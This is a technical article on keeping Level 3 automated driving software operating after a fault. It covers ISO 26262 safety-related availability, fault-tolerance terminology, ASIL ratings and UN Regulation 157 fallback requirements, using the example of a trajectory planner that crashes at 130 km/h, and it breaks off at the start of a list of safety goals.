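# Keeping Level 3 Automated Driving Software Running After a Failure Until the Car Is Safe

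## Level 3 driving and why the software cannot simply switch off

A Level 3 car drives itself under set conditions, such as on a motorway in dry weather, and the person behind the wheel may look away from the road while it does so. The term comes from SAE J3016, a document from the engineering society SAE International that sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Because the person might not be watching the road, losing the driving function would itself be hazardous. The software therefore has to keep driving after part of it fails, until the person has taken over or the car has reached a safe state. Functional safety engineers, who try to keep malfunctioning vehicle electronics from injuring people, call this need safety-related availability.

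Most driver assistance electronics can shut down when they fail because a person is already driving. For example, a stability control unit that detects a fault in itself lights a warning lamp and switches off, and the driver continues with steering and brakes that work much as they would in a car without stability control. A Level 3 system does the driving itself while it is on, so no person is already in control if it shuts down.

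### Who has to act after a failure

J3016 calls the moment-by-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating and watching the road the dynamic driving task. At Level 2 the car can steer and brake, but the driver has to watch the road. According to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Wo Deutschland beim automatisierten Fahren steht* (2026), a set of questions and answers from the German news agency dpa, the driver must stay attentive at all times and be able to intervene. So when a Level 2 system fails, the driver has to act immediately. Mercedes-Benz is introducing a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways at up to 130 km/h, but they still have to watch the road.

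At Level 3 the driver may stop watching the traffic in certain situations, but must be able to take over on request, given enough lead time. J3016 calls this person the fallback-ready user, and regulators call the request a transition demand. At Level 4 the occupants are passengers, and the system must handle its own failures without them.

In J3016, "fallback" means the response to a failure, or to the end of the conditions in which the system can drive. The user or the system either takes over the dynamic driving task or brings the car to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stop. The user is responsible for the fallback at Level 3, while the system is responsible at Level 4. A Level 3 car that stops by itself when the user does not respond (engineers call this a minimal risk manoeuvre) therefore does more than the definition of Level 3 requires. Regulators demand this manoeuvre,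 notably in UN Regulation 157, the international approval rule for automated lane keeping, as do designers who do not want a life to depend on how quickly the user takes over.

Even without that extra demand, the software cannot stop when it fails, because something has to steer during the lead time the user gets to take over. This may be part of why Christoph Stiller, who heads a measurement and control institute at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, told dpa that Levels 3 and 4 are about equally demanding technically and differ mainly in their use.

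### A planner crash at 130 km/h

Suppose a car is travelling at 130 km/h on a motorway, with Level 3 on and the driver reading, when its trajectory planner crashes. Many times a second, this program works out the path and speed the car should follow over the next few seconds. The cameras and steering motor still work, but the car no longer receives new paths to follow.

A driver assistance system would sound a chime, show a message and let go of the steering. At this speed the car covers 36 metres every second. Suppose the road bends with a radius of 1,000 metres, which is gentle for a motorway, and the wheels return to straight ahead. The car then leaves the centre of its lane by roughly

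v²t² / 2R

where v is the speed, t the time since the crash and R the radius of the bend. In a lane 3.75 metres wide, a car 1.9 metres wide has a little over 0.9 metres to spare on each side. It uses that up in about 1.2 seconds. A driver who needs five seconds to look up, understand the message and steer would by then be 16 metres from the centre of the lane, which on most motorways means through the barrier or across the other lanes. On a straight road the drift is slower, though nobody is braking for the traffic ahead either.

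These figures are only illustrative, and a well-designed car would not let its wheels straighten immediately. It could follow the last path the planner produced before the software crashed. That would work for a few seconds at best, because the old path doesn't account for anything that has moved since. Braking hard in the lane is not much better, because it leaves the car stationary in fast traffic.

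### Faults, failures and the rating of risk

Most of the vocabulary for this comes from ISO 26262, the international functional safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, first published in 2011 and revised in 2018. It defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause an element to fail, an error as a discrepancy between a computed value and the correct one, and a failure as the termination of an intended behaviour because of a fault.

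In the motorway car, the fault might be a check that a programmer left out of the planner's code two years ago. The omission did no harm until an odd lane layout at a junction made the program write past the end of a list. The corrupted memory is the error, and the planner's crash is the failure. The crashed planner is then a fault in the driving system as a whole, which fails only if nothing else can produce a path. Nearly all availability engineering aims to keep the planner's failure from causing the driving system to fail.

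Faults are either random or systematic. Random hardware faults occur unpredictably, when a component wears out or a particle flips a memory cell. Engineers can estimate how often they occur, and a second identical computer helps a great deal because two machines seldom break independently in the same second. Systematic faults are in the design or the code, and they recur whenever their trigger does. All software faults are systematic. A second computer running a copy of the same planner on the same data would crash at the same junction, so duplication would not help the car in the example.

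ISO 26262 also grades how much rigour a function needs, using an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A (lowest) to D (highest). Analysts rate each hazardous event on three scales. Severity (S0 to S3) is how serious the injury could be, exposure (E0 to E4) is how commonly the car is in a situation where the injury could happen, and controllability (C0 to C3) is how likely the driver is to prevent it, with C3 the least likely. S3, E4 and C3 together give ASIL D. Each step down on any one scale lowers the result by one level, and below ASIL A ordinary quality management is enough.

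The same planner crash in the same code can receive a higher ASIL at Level 3 than at Level 2. At 130 km/h the possible injuries are fatal, which gives S3, and motorway driving is common enough for E4. If a Level 2 driver is attentive, an analyst could argue for C2, meaning that most drivers would cope, and arrive at ASIL C. C3 is hard to avoid for a Level 3 driver who is reading, and the result is ASIL D. The scales leave room for judgement and another analyst might choose different ratings, but there is little doubt that the ASIL should be higher when the driver is reading.

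The last basic term is the safe state, which ISO 26262 defines as an operating mode, in case of a failure, without an unreasonable level of risk. "Off" can be a safe state for a Level 2 system, since an attentive driver remains, but not for the Level 3 car at 130 km/h. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022) point out that the standards disagree on whether the safe state is the same as the minimal risk condition, the car at a standstill. ISO/DIS 21448, a draft standard on hazards that arise without any fault, equates the two, while ISO/TR 4804, a technical report on automated driving, keeps them apart. Stolte and colleagues also keep them apart, because a minimal risk condition is the state that the car's safety mechanisms bring it to, and the risk there may still be too high. A car standing in the middle lane at night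 is an example.

### Availability as uptime, and availability for safety

People who run computer services also use the word availability, but they mean uptime, the share of time for which a service works. High uptime is not enough to keep a car safe. Suppose the planner crashes once in 1,000 hours of driving and restarts in two seconds. Its uptime is 99.99994 per cent, which would be excellent for a web shop, but each crash leaves the car without a planner for 72 metres of motorway, far enough to leave the lane on the bend described above.

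BMW's Level 3 system did not work in roadworks, in rain or below 3°C, according to BMWBLOG. That is poor availability for a customer in a German winter, but it is not a safety problem as long as the system does not start in those conditions and the driver keeps driving.

Safety-related availability is therefore a narrower requirement than uptime, but harder to meet. It applies only while the system is driving, until the person has taken over or the car is safe. During that time, even a rare gap of a second or two may be too long. ISO 26262 gives guidance on such requirements, but the familiar approach of detecting a fault and switching off still influences much of how engineers think about safe states.

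### Fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational

Engineers use short labels for how a system behaves after a fault, but they do not agree on what the labels mean. Stolte and colleagues reviewed the automotive literature and found many publications on automated vehicles that used the labels without defining them. ISO 26262, ISO/DIS 21448 and SAE J3016 do not define them either.

"Fail-operational" is the term used least consistently. Some authors use it for a system that keeps a core function running just long enough to reach a defined state, though one source expects full functionality until then. Others use it for a system that continues normal operation with no stop planned. A supplier and a carmaker could therefore sign a contract for a "fail-operational" planner when one expects it to drive the car to the next exit and the other expects it to reach only the hard shoulder.

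Stolte and colleagues' taxonomy sorts the labels by whether the system has a fault, whether it can maintain a safe state, whether it still provides its specified function, and whether it does so with at least nominal performance. They define a safe state more broadly than ISO 26262 does, as any state in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. Nominal performance is the performance expected of the system when it has no fault.

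| Term | Fault present | Maintains a safe state | Provides its function | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | no | yes | yes | nominal or better |
| Fail-operational | yes | yes | yes | nominal or better |
| Fail-degraded | yes | yes | yes | below nominal |
| Fail-safe | yes | yes | no | none |
| Fail-unsafe | yes | no | irrelevant | irrelevant |

They also express this mathematically. For a combination of faults f, the operability o(f) is 1 if the system is in a safe state and provides its function, 0 if it is in a safe state but does not provide its function, and −1 if it is not in a safe state. A system is fail-operational for f when o(f) = 1 and its available performance is at least nominal. It is fail-degraded when o(f) = 1 and its available performance is below nominal.

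The f in the brackets matters because a label applies to a system together with a particular combination of faults. Automotive engineers commonly assume a single fault at a time, and a design that is fail-operational under that assumption may be fail-unsafe when two faults coincide. One combination that the designers did not cover makes the label false for the system as a whole. Calling a computer "fail-operational" without naming the faults is therefore incomplete. Naming them is hard for software, because nobody has a complete list of the faults in a large program.

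The label also depends on whether it describes a component or the whole system. Stolte and colleagues give the example of a steer-by-wire system, in which electronics alone set the steering angle, with two motors acting on the steering rack. If motor A develops a fault and a built-in mechanism stops it from applying torque, motor A is fail-safe. If motor B can supply the full nominal torque by itself, the steering system is fail-operational for this fault. If motor B can supply less, but enough to drive safely, the steering system is fail-degraded. A component can therefore switch off without stopping the system, provided that the remaining components can do enough of its work.

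The same is true of the planner. If it crashes and a second planner of equal ability that does not share the fault takes over, the driving system is fail-operational for that crash. If the replacement can only hold the lane and slow down, the system is fail-degraded. If there is no replacement, the system is fail-unsafe, even if the planner shut itself down cleanly. For the same reason, Stolte and colleagues avoid the popular term "fail-silent", which describes a component that stops all output when it fails. They argue that when other components expect continuous output, sudden silence also carries information.

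The taxonomy's definitions describe a system's state after a fault but set no limit on how long the system has to stay in that state. A Level 3 car needs to be fail-degraded first, driving on for some seconds or minutes, usually with reduced performance, and then fail-safe, coming to a stop and ceasing to drive. Much of the industry calls this whole sequence fail-operational. WardsAuto, for instance, reports that Mercedes's newest Level 2 system "lacks the full fail-operational architecture that defines higher levels" under the SAE scheme. In the loose sense of the term, that is a fair description of what a Level 3 car needs, but it is wrong about J3016, which does not define the term and assigns the Level 3 fallback to the user.

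### Where Level 3 stands in late 2026

The two German carmakers that brought Level 3 to market have withdrawn it for now. Mercedes introduced its Drive Pilot in 2022 and BMW its Personal Pilot L3 in March 2024. According to heise's *Autonomous Driving*, the BMW system worked at up to 60 km/h on motorways with physically separated lanes, and the Mercedes system at up to 95 km/h in Germany from the end of 2024. Both limits were well below the 130 km/h in the example. Mercedes left the option out of the revised S-Class in January 2026, and BMW dropped it with the facelift of the 7 Series that spring.

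BMW's reason is commercial. BMWBLOG reported that Joachim Post, the company's head of development, said "demand for this was not at a stage where we could be profitable" and that BMW would pursue higher levels once it had a feasible business model. Padeanu (2026) later reported the same position in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, with demand still weak and development continuing.

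Mercedes has given several reasons. It told WardsAuto that it had reassessed the value to customers and the regulatory position in the United States, where each state grants approval separately. A January 2026 press report relayed by Slashdot said the company cited middling demand and high production costs. In November 2026 its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, conceded that the early Level 3 system had limited practical use, according to *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

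The evidence does not show that the cost of redundancy put an end to these products, and neither company names redundancy as the reason in these accounts. WardsAuto reports that turning Mercedes's new Level 2 system into a Level 3 one would mainly require fully redundant steering, braking and power, but does not give this as a reason for the withdrawal. For BMW, Carscoops, citing Auto News, attributes the expense to lidar sensors, computing hardware and extra validation. Some of that hardware and validation may well serve redundancy.

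It is unclear whether Mercedes will return to Level 3. WardsAuto reported work on a later version for speeds of up to 81 mph (130 km/h), which would match the car in the example. Burzer said more recently that Mercedes will concentrate on Level 2, skip Level 3 and move to Level 4, with production cars only after 2030. The later statement is presumably the better guide, though plans in this industry have changed before.

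China, by contrast, is moving ahead with Level 3 driving. In December 2025 the industry ministry conditionally approved two Level 3 electric models, from Changan and Arcfox, for trials on selected roads in Chongqing and Beijing, and in July 2026 China published a mandatory national safety standard for automated driving systems, according to Xinhua's *Volkswagen entame des essais routiers de conduite autonome de niveau 3 dans* (2026). A second batch of approvals is in preparation, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026).

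Volkswagen announced on 26 October 2026 that it had a permit to test Level 3 cars on public roads in Hefei, in eastern China. The permit also covers large-scale data collection, and the company wants the technology ready by 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *Volkswagen begins Level 3 autonomous driving road tests in east China* (2026). In July, China Daily's *VW targets rollout of L3 capabilities in China in 2027* (2026) had given the delivery target as the second half of 2027.

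## What ISO 26262 says about software that must stay available

ISO 26262 has twelve parts, and an engineer building a Level 3 planner will mostly need two of them. Part 6 covers software development and consists largely of requirements, which a developer must meet to claim compliance. Part 10 consists of guidelines, including the clause on safety-related availability, so nothing in that clause is a requirement. ISO describes Part 10 as having "an informative character only", and if it conflicts with another part, the other part applies.

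The clause is also fairly new. The foreword of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018) lists guidance on fault tolerance among the main changes since the first edition. Earlier car electronics had little need for it. As late as 2016, the SAE technical paper *Architectural Concepts for Fail-Operational Automotive Systems* described switching off a safety-related system's function after an error as still sufficient, though growing automation was already raising the demands on availability.

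### Clause 12 of Part 10

Clause 12 (pages 60 to 72) gives guidance on availability. The right-hand column below applies its topics to the planner that crashes while the car is travelling at 130 km/h.

| Subject | Starts on page | Question for the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Operating states in which availability is safety-related | 61 | When is losing the planner dangerous? |
| Preventing hazardous events after a fault | 61 | What keeps the car in its lane after the crash? |
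| Operation after the fault reaction | 62 | How may the car drive on, and for how long? |
| Example of a fault-tolerant system | 63 | (worked example) |
| ASIL decomposition | 68 | Can two planners share one ASIL D requirement? |
| Quantitative analysis of random hardware faults | 69 | How often will the planner's computers break? |
| Software fault avoidance and tolerance | 71 | What if the fault is in the code? |

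The worked example takes up about five of the clause's twelve pages, the hardware analysis about two, and software about one. China adopted the clause in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Road Vehicles* (2022), in force since July 2023. In that version, the software part takes up less than a page.

The subjects follow the order of a design project. Engineers first decide when the function must stay available, which for the planner is while Level 3 is on. They then need a way to prevent an accident after a fault, and on the bend in the earlier example it must work within about 1.2 seconds.

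A Level 3 system differs most from older electronics in its "operation after the fault reaction." The fault reaction is whatever the design does once it has detected the fault. A stability control unit switches off and does nothing further. A Level 3 car keeps driving on whatever still works, so the engineers must also specify that stretch of driving, including its length. They may also split the requirement between two sufficiently independent planners so that each can have a lower ASIL, which ISO calls ASIL decomposition.

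The hardware pages of ISO 26262 concern faults that have a measurable rate, but even there the usual methods need adapting. The two standard methods are fault tree analysis, which works back from an unwanted event to the combinations of faults that could cause it, and FMEDA (failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis), which lists how each part can fail, how often, and what share of those failures the diagnostics catch. According to van Bergen's Stuttgart dissertation, *Method for a simulation-based safety verification of fault tolerant systems* (2023), both suit fault-tolerant systems only to a limited extent. Such a system keeps operating after a detected fault, so the effect of the next fault depends on which manoeuvre the car is performing and how long that takes. Van Bergen uses a Markov model, which represents the system as a set of states with a rate for each move between them.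 He identifies the states by injecting single and multiple faults in simulations and takes the rates from fault trees for the individual components.

Van Bergen applied this to a car's electrical power supply, but a developer can't simply apply it to the planner's code. Software does not wear out or age, and no mature probabilistic method exists for it, as an annex to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018) states.

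### Avoiding software faults, or tolerating them

The software page of clause 12 describes two approaches, avoiding faults and tolerating them. A developer can work to keep the planner from crashing, or design the car to keep driving when the planner crashes.

Most of Part 6 is about avoidance. Coding guidelines, reviews, static analysis (software that examines code without running it) and unit tests are meant to find mistakes like the missing check in the planner's code. Part 6 grades many such measures by ASIL, using "+" for a recommendation and "++" for a stronger one. For example, restricting the size of software components gets "++" at every ASIL, while keeping components apart in memory gets "+" at ASIL A to C and "++" at D. A developer who relies on avoidance alone builds one planner and develops it to the full ASIL of the requirement to keep driving.

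Relying on careful development alone avoids the need for a second planner and for switching logic that could itself go wrong. However, careful work makes faults rarer without showing that none are left. Part 6 of ISO 26262 lists signs of excessive complexity, including highly branched control flow, difficulty in reaching the required test coverage, and a design that only a few experts understand. A motorway planner is likely to show at least one of them.

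Fault tolerance assumes that some fault remains in the software. The system therefore needs a way to detect the failure and a backup that can produce a path, such as a simpler planner written separately.

Van Bergen regards fault tolerance as unavoidable for functions such as steering and braking, because without it a fault could leave the car uncontrollable. The argument is strongest for hardware, since even a well-designed cable can break. A program without faults would never need a backup, so whether software needs one depends on how far one trusts the development process. Full trust is hard to justify for a program as large as a planner.

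### What Part 6 requires

Clause 12 is only guidance, but the requirements in Part 6 apply to software that has to keep running. Suppose the system engineers write a technical safety requirement that the car must have a valid path for ten seconds after any single fault. A planner crash could violate that requirement, so under Part 6 the developers must derive software safety requirements from it. ISO's examples of what these may cover include functions that let the system reach or maintain a safe or degraded state, and the software's fault tolerance. The developers must also consider timing constraints and every operating mode and transition that affects the software. ISO's examples include degraded operation.

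They then assign these requirements to software components, and each component must meet the highest ASIL of any requirement assigned to it. The result depends on the original requirement. If the system engineers required only that the planner never output a wrong path, a planner that crashes and outputs nothing would comply.

Next, the developers analyse the software architecture for weaknesses. Depending on the results, they must add safety mechanisms that detect and handle errors. To detect errors, a program can check that values are in range, compare signals from different sources, or use codes that reveal corrupted data. A watchdog, which is a separate circuit or program that checks for a regular signal from the software it monitors, would detect the planner's crash.

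ISO's list for error handling begins with deactivation "in order to achieve and maintain a safe state". That doesn't help at 130 km/h, but several of the other entries might:

- Recovery. The program returns to a saved state, moves on to a new valid one, repeats the computation, or tries an alternative routine (a "recovery block"). Repeating the computation on the same odd lane layout would crash the planner again. Moving on to newer sensor data might not.
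- Graceful degradation, in which the system gives up less important functions to protect the ones that safety depends on. The car could stop offering lane changes and keep only lane holding and braking.
- Homogeneous redundancy, meaning similar software run more than once. ISO describes it as aimed mainly at transient faults and random hardware faults, so it would not have saved the planner.
- Diverse redundancy, with dissimilar software in each parallel path. This is the entry that ISO aims at systematic faults.

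Error-correcting codes and control of access to shared resources complete the list.

### A standard for systems that can switch off

Part 6 has some guidance for systems that must keep running, but most of its detail suits systems that may shut down. Its detection methods establish that something is wrong, which is nearly all a system needs if it can then switch off. Automotive IQ's *The first level-3 automated vehicle is on the road* says that deactivating or resetting the faulty function is the most common response in today's vehicles, and that ISO 26262 covers this response well.

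The annex on safety analysis in Part 6 has the same emphasis. It suggests guide words for examining a signal between two components, such as late, early, absent, too high and too low. The worked example that follows deals with values that are too high, too low or inconsistent, and it handles them with a guard, a small component that limits or checks the signal before passing it on. The example does not cover an absent signal. A guard can reject a bad path, but if the planner has crashed, there is no path to check and the car needs another source for one.

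In another example from the annex, a less critical program blocks a safety-related one, which then misses its deadline. Checkpoints and a timeout detect the problem, and the system can then start "a suitable reaction". Switching off is the obvious reaction for a unit that can do so, but choosing a reaction for a Level 3 car takes most of the effort.

The annex also covers the fault in the planner. It states that code-level safety analysis, for errors such as access beyond the end of an array, is "neither required nor considered necessary". The reasons are that careful development leaves little risk of such errors, and that they usually have the same outward effects as failures the architectural analysis has already covered. The second reason is sound here, since an engineer who has planned for the planner to stop producing output does not need to know which line of code stopped it. The first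 is harder to rely on if the planner has no backup.

### What the developer has to decide

Part 6 of ISO 26262 leaves the developer to make at least four decisions about software that must stay available. Part 10 is guidance, so it cannot settle them with binding requirements.

ISO 26262 sets no threshold for when high-integrity development is enough by itself. It lists factors to weigh: how critical the fault is, whether a better design would remove it, how effective the development measures and run-time mechanisms are, and how complex the software is. Under the standard, run-time mechanisms are not always necessary, but an argument from development measures alone is "less suitable" for more complex software. One team could argue that a small lane-holding program developed to ASIL D needs no backup, another could add a backup to the same program, and both might comply. At ASIL C and D, the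 assessor has considerable discretion in the functional safety assessment that follows, so whether development measures are enough may depend on the assessor.

ISO 26262 explains the purpose of diverse software but lists it only among the things that error handling "can include". If a developer has concluded that development measures are not enough for a systematic fault, a second copy of the program would not help because it would have the same fault. The remaining options are recovery, degradation or a different program. Part 6 does not rank these options by ASIL, although it ranks notations and design principles that way, and it gives no measure of how different two programs must be.

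**Does a restart count as continued operation?** ISO's list includes recovery, and developers have to consider timing, but Part 6 has no rule for the time when the program is restarting. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) defines availability as a product's capability to provide a stated function "if demanded", under given conditions over its lifetime, which doesn't settle the question either. On a strict reading, a planner that is asked for a path during a restart is unavailable. A more practical reading accepts a gap if it ends before anything hazardous can happen. On that reading, a restart of 0.2 seconds might be acceptable on the bend described earlier, but one of two seconds would not be unless something else steered in the meantime.

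Under Part 6, the backup software for the degraded mode takes the ASIL of the requirements assigned to it, but someone still has to assign those requirements. A backup planner drives only after the main planner has failed, when there may be no further backup. This weighs against developing it less rigorously, even though it might drive for only a minute in the car's whole life.

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes addressing this last problem by grading the robustness and reliability of a car's fallbacks in four classes, T0 to T3, and counting this "transferability" as part of controllability when analysts determine the ASIL. Some grading of this kind would be useful, since controllability currently covers people and not backup software. But under ISO 26262, analysts rate hazards as if the system had no safety mechanisms of its own, so that the rating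 can determine how good those mechanisms must be. If a good fallback lowered the ASIL, it would also lower the rigour required of the fallback.

### Open on purpose, or simply silent

Some of this freedom is deliberate. ISO intends the standard as a framework that companies fit into their own development processes, and a list of mandatory mechanisms that suited a motorway planner would suit a window lifter badly. The standard deliberately leaves open the choice between avoidance and tolerance, and it makes the choice of mechanism depend on the developer's analysis. It also leaves the time limits open because they vary with speed, road and vehicle. Nominal performance, meaning how well a planner without faults should drive, is also outside its scope.

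The restart question looks more like a real gap in the standard. There is no principled reason to leave it open, and it arises for almost any program that a watchdog can reboot. The same is true of how much integrity a mode needs if it runs rarely and briefly, and of how different two programs need to be. The lack of a way to calculate software availability is a different matter, because ISO can hardly standardise a method that does not exist.

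Others have raised similar concerns. More than three years after clause 12 appeared, the SAE research report *Unsettled Issues in Drive-by-Wire and Automated Driving System Availability* (Hemphill, 2022) listed the time of operation, the performance and the exposure after a first fault as aspects of availability that the industry had yet to settle. Hemphill argues that an agreed approach would simplify development and give regulation and liability a consistent framework. eSOL, a software supplier, says that many of the components carmakers want to reuse have fail-safe behaviour built in. A proven module that switches itself off when it detects a fault may be unsuitable for a Level 3 system.

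Even with these gaps, ISO 26262 is useful for Level 3. *Deriving Architectural Requirements for SAE J3016 TM Level 3 System* (2025) uses the standard to work out what an architecture needs so that the car can keep driving and start a minimal risk manoeuvre despite random hardware failures and systematic failures. Engineers have to derive these requirements because they cannot look them up in the standard.

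### The third edition

ISO is revising ISO 26262. The comment period on the second working drafts of Part 1, the vocabulary, and Part 9, which covers ASIL decomposition and dependent failures, closed on 3 March 2026. The draft of Part 7, on production and operation, has completed the same stage. A working draft is an early step in ISO's procedure, and national standards bodies have yet to hold a formal vote. ISO marked the 2018 version of Part 10 for revision in July 2024.

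The published scopes of these three drafts do not mention fail-operational systems or availability. The clearest public account of what to expect comes from UL, an assessment company, rather than the drafters. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) lists fail-operational systems, machine learning and predictive maintenance among the topics the new edition needs to cover, and gives 2027 as the expected publication date. That date looks tight, given the stage the drafts had reached in March 2026.

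In its description of the topic, UL calls for enough redundancy to "continue full operation" after a fault, typically through independent hardware. But a Level 3 car only needs to keep operating well enough to reach a handover or a safe stop, and independent hardware would not fix the planner's missing check. If the new edition closely followed UL's description, it would improve the hardware guidance, which is already more detailed, and leave the page on software mostly unchanged.

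The third edition will come too late for some cars, because the scope sections of its drafts exempt systems already under development when it is published, as the 2018 edition did. A carmaker designing a Level 3 system in December 2026 can therefore expect to work with the 2018 text.

### ISO/TS 5083 and ISO/PAS 8800

Two newer ISO documents cover matters that ISO 26262 leaves out. One, ISO/TS 5083, is a technical specification for the automated driving system as a whole. According to the scope text published by BSI, the British standards body, it gives guidance on achieving and demonstrating the safety of Level 3 and Level 4 features during design, verification, validation and the period after the cars are on the road. It also outlines cybersecurity considerations.

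ISO/TS 5083 takes a wider view of availability than ISO 26262. An ISO 26262 analysis starts from malfunctions, but a Level 3 car may also have to hand over control or stop because of fog, even when every component is working correctly. It makes sense to plan for both cases together, since the same manoeuvre may have to serve for each. However, ISO/TS 5083 is also guidance, and it too exempts systems that were in operation or under development before it was published.

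ISO/PAS 8800 covers components that use artificial intelligence. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It tailors and extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to provide a framework for making convincing safety claims about AI-based systems in vehicles (*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, 2026). ISO 21448 covers hazards from functions that are inadequate but not broken.

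The combination matters because a learned planner can fail in ways that ISO 26262 does not fit well. Suppose a neural network produces the paths, and its training data contained nothing like the odd lane layout at the junction. The network runs on time, no memory is corrupted and the watchdog receives its regular signals, but the path leads into the barrier. The code contains no error or missing check for a reviewer to find. Fault avoidance then has to include the choice of training data and tests on unusual roads, and fault tolerance needs a monitor that can recognise a bad path as well as a missing one. A second network trained on the same data might well make the same mistake.

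## Deciding which functions must stay available, and for how long

ISO 26262 leaves the carmaker to decide which functions must survive a fault and how long they must keep running. Regulators have settled part of this for lane keeping on motorways. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the approval rules for systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic, so it would cover the motorway car whose planner crashes. It gives times and a braking limit, but no ASIL and no deadline for switching to a backup, so the carmaker has to work those out from a hazard analysis and some arithmetic.

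### What Regulation 157 requires after a failure

The active system has to do all the driving and manage "all situations including failures". After a failure, the rules run in stages:

| Stage | What the system does | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| It detects a failure | Issues a transition demand | immediately |
| The demand is running | Keeps driving; may slow down, but normally may not stop | none |
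| The user has not reacted | Makes the warning stronger and adds one the user can feel | after 4 s at the latest |
| The user still has not reacted | Starts the minimal risk manoeuvre | after 10 s at the earliest |
| The manoeuvre is running | Brakes to a standstill, aiming not to exceed a limit | 4.0 m/s² |
| The failure is severe | May start the manoeuvre at once, and may brake harder | no wait |
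| The car is standing | Switches off, leaves the hazard lights on, stays put until a person moves the car | none |

The system must wait at least 10 seconds for the user, but it may wait longer, because the paragraph sets no maximum. How long people need depends on what they were doing. The braking limit is an aim, and the system may exceed it for very short periods, for instance with a jolt of the brakes to rouse the user. Any braking demand above 5 m/s² counts as an emergency manoeuvre, which the regulation reserves for an imminent collision.

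Both figures were already in the original 2020 regulation. The version that took effect in January 2023 raised the top speed from 60 to 130 km/h but left both figures unchanged, and they still appear to be in force. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), an online record of the amendments, lists four later supplements, and none of the summaries mentions a change to either figure. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a further draft, due for a vote in March 2027, that deals with approvals spanning several countries.

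A second regulation may soon apply to the same cars. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems in general, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. If a proposal recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) takes effect, Regulation 157 would no longer apply to lane keeping systems approved under the new rules. The new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management and safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe, than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). That probably gives carmakers more room to argue for their own times. The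 4 m/s² braking figure still appears in at least one place, a proposal recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) to add it to the fallback entries of a parallel technical regulation.

Regulation 157 also implies that functions other than steering and braking must stay available. The car has to warn the user by light and by sound or touch, so some display and some loudspeaker or vibrating seat must keep working after the planner fails. The car also has to detect that the user is holding the wheel and is attentive before it hands over control. A user who steers firmly enough can take over without this check, so losing the driver-monitoring camera would make the handover less smooth but would not prevent it. Once stopped, the car must still keep the brakes applied and the hazard lights on.

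### Whether a planner crash is a severe failure

The exemption for severe failures is appealing because it would let the car start braking at once. From 130 km/h, braking at 4 m/s² takes 9 seconds and 163 metres. Waiting for the user first adds 10 seconds and 361 metres, during which the backup software has to keep driving.

The definitions make it hard to claim the exemption for a planner crash. Under Regulation 157, any single failure specific to the system's operation is an ordinary failure. One of the regulation's examples, the loss of the calculation data needed for the car's driving path, is almost exactly what happens when the planner crashes. A severe failure must affect safe operation and also have a very low probability of occurring, like the probabilities engineers use for essential components such as an electronic control unit. Nobody has a mature way to calculate such a probability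 for software, but a planner that crashes once in 1,000 hours would surely not qualify.

The manufacturer declares which failures it treats as severe, and a technical service, the body that tests the car for approval, reviews the safety approach behind the declaration. The manufacturer could try to persuade the technical service that a planner crash is severe, but designing the backup on the assumption that this will work would be unwise. The rest of this example therefore includes the 10-second wait.

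After a severe failure, the system may be unable to meet the regulation's other requirements, but it must still aim to hand control back safely, so some part of it must keep running.

### The hazard analysis

Mudunuri and Jayakumar (2025), in *Deriving Architectural Requirements for SAE J3016 Level 3 System*, use Regulation 157 as the baseline for their safety goals, the top-level requirements that come out of an ISO 26262 hazard analysis. They derive architectural requirements from these goals and conclude that a Level 3 system has to be fail-operational, in the looser sense of the term, against three kinds of failure: single-point failures, where one fault is enough; plausible dual-point failures, where two faults combine, such as a planner crash and a backup that had already failed unnoticed; and common-cause failures, where one cause disables several parts.

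Starting from Regulation 157 ensures that the safety goals cover the legal requirements. But the regulation requires less after a severe failure, partly because such failures are rare, whereas an ISO 26262 hazard analysis rates the consequences of losing a function regardless of how often the function will fail. A carmaker who copied safety goals straight from the regulation could therefore end up with goals that are too weak for the worst failures.

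*Derive Safety Requirements for Automated Driving* (Schönemann, 2019) describes a method for the analysis. The analyst splits the system's use into scenarios, looks for possible malfunctions in each and rates them. Each safety goal inherits the ASIL of its hazard. The analyst then breaks each goal into requirements for sensing, planning and acting, and derives test cases from those requirements.

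For the motorway scene the ratings might look like this:

| Function lost while Level 3 is driving | Consequence at 130 km/h | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | The car leaves its lane at the next bend | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |
| Braking | The car hits traffic that slows down ahead | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |
| Trajectory planning | Either of these | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |

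The planner's rating matches the earlier one, and the same reasoning gives S3 and C3 for steering and braking.

The exposure rating for braking is more open to argument. If a car has no brakes, even gentle braking by the car in front can cause a collision. For example, if it is following 65 metres behind another car that slows at 2 m/s², the gap closes after 8 seconds, with a speed difference of 58 km/h. Gentle braking happens on nearly every motorway trip, which supports E4. An analyst who considered only hard braking might judge it uncommon, choose E3 and arrive at ASIL C. ISO 26262 warns analysts against dividing situations so finely that the ASIL drops, and considering only hard braking could have that effect.

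Three safety goals follow, all at ASIL D:

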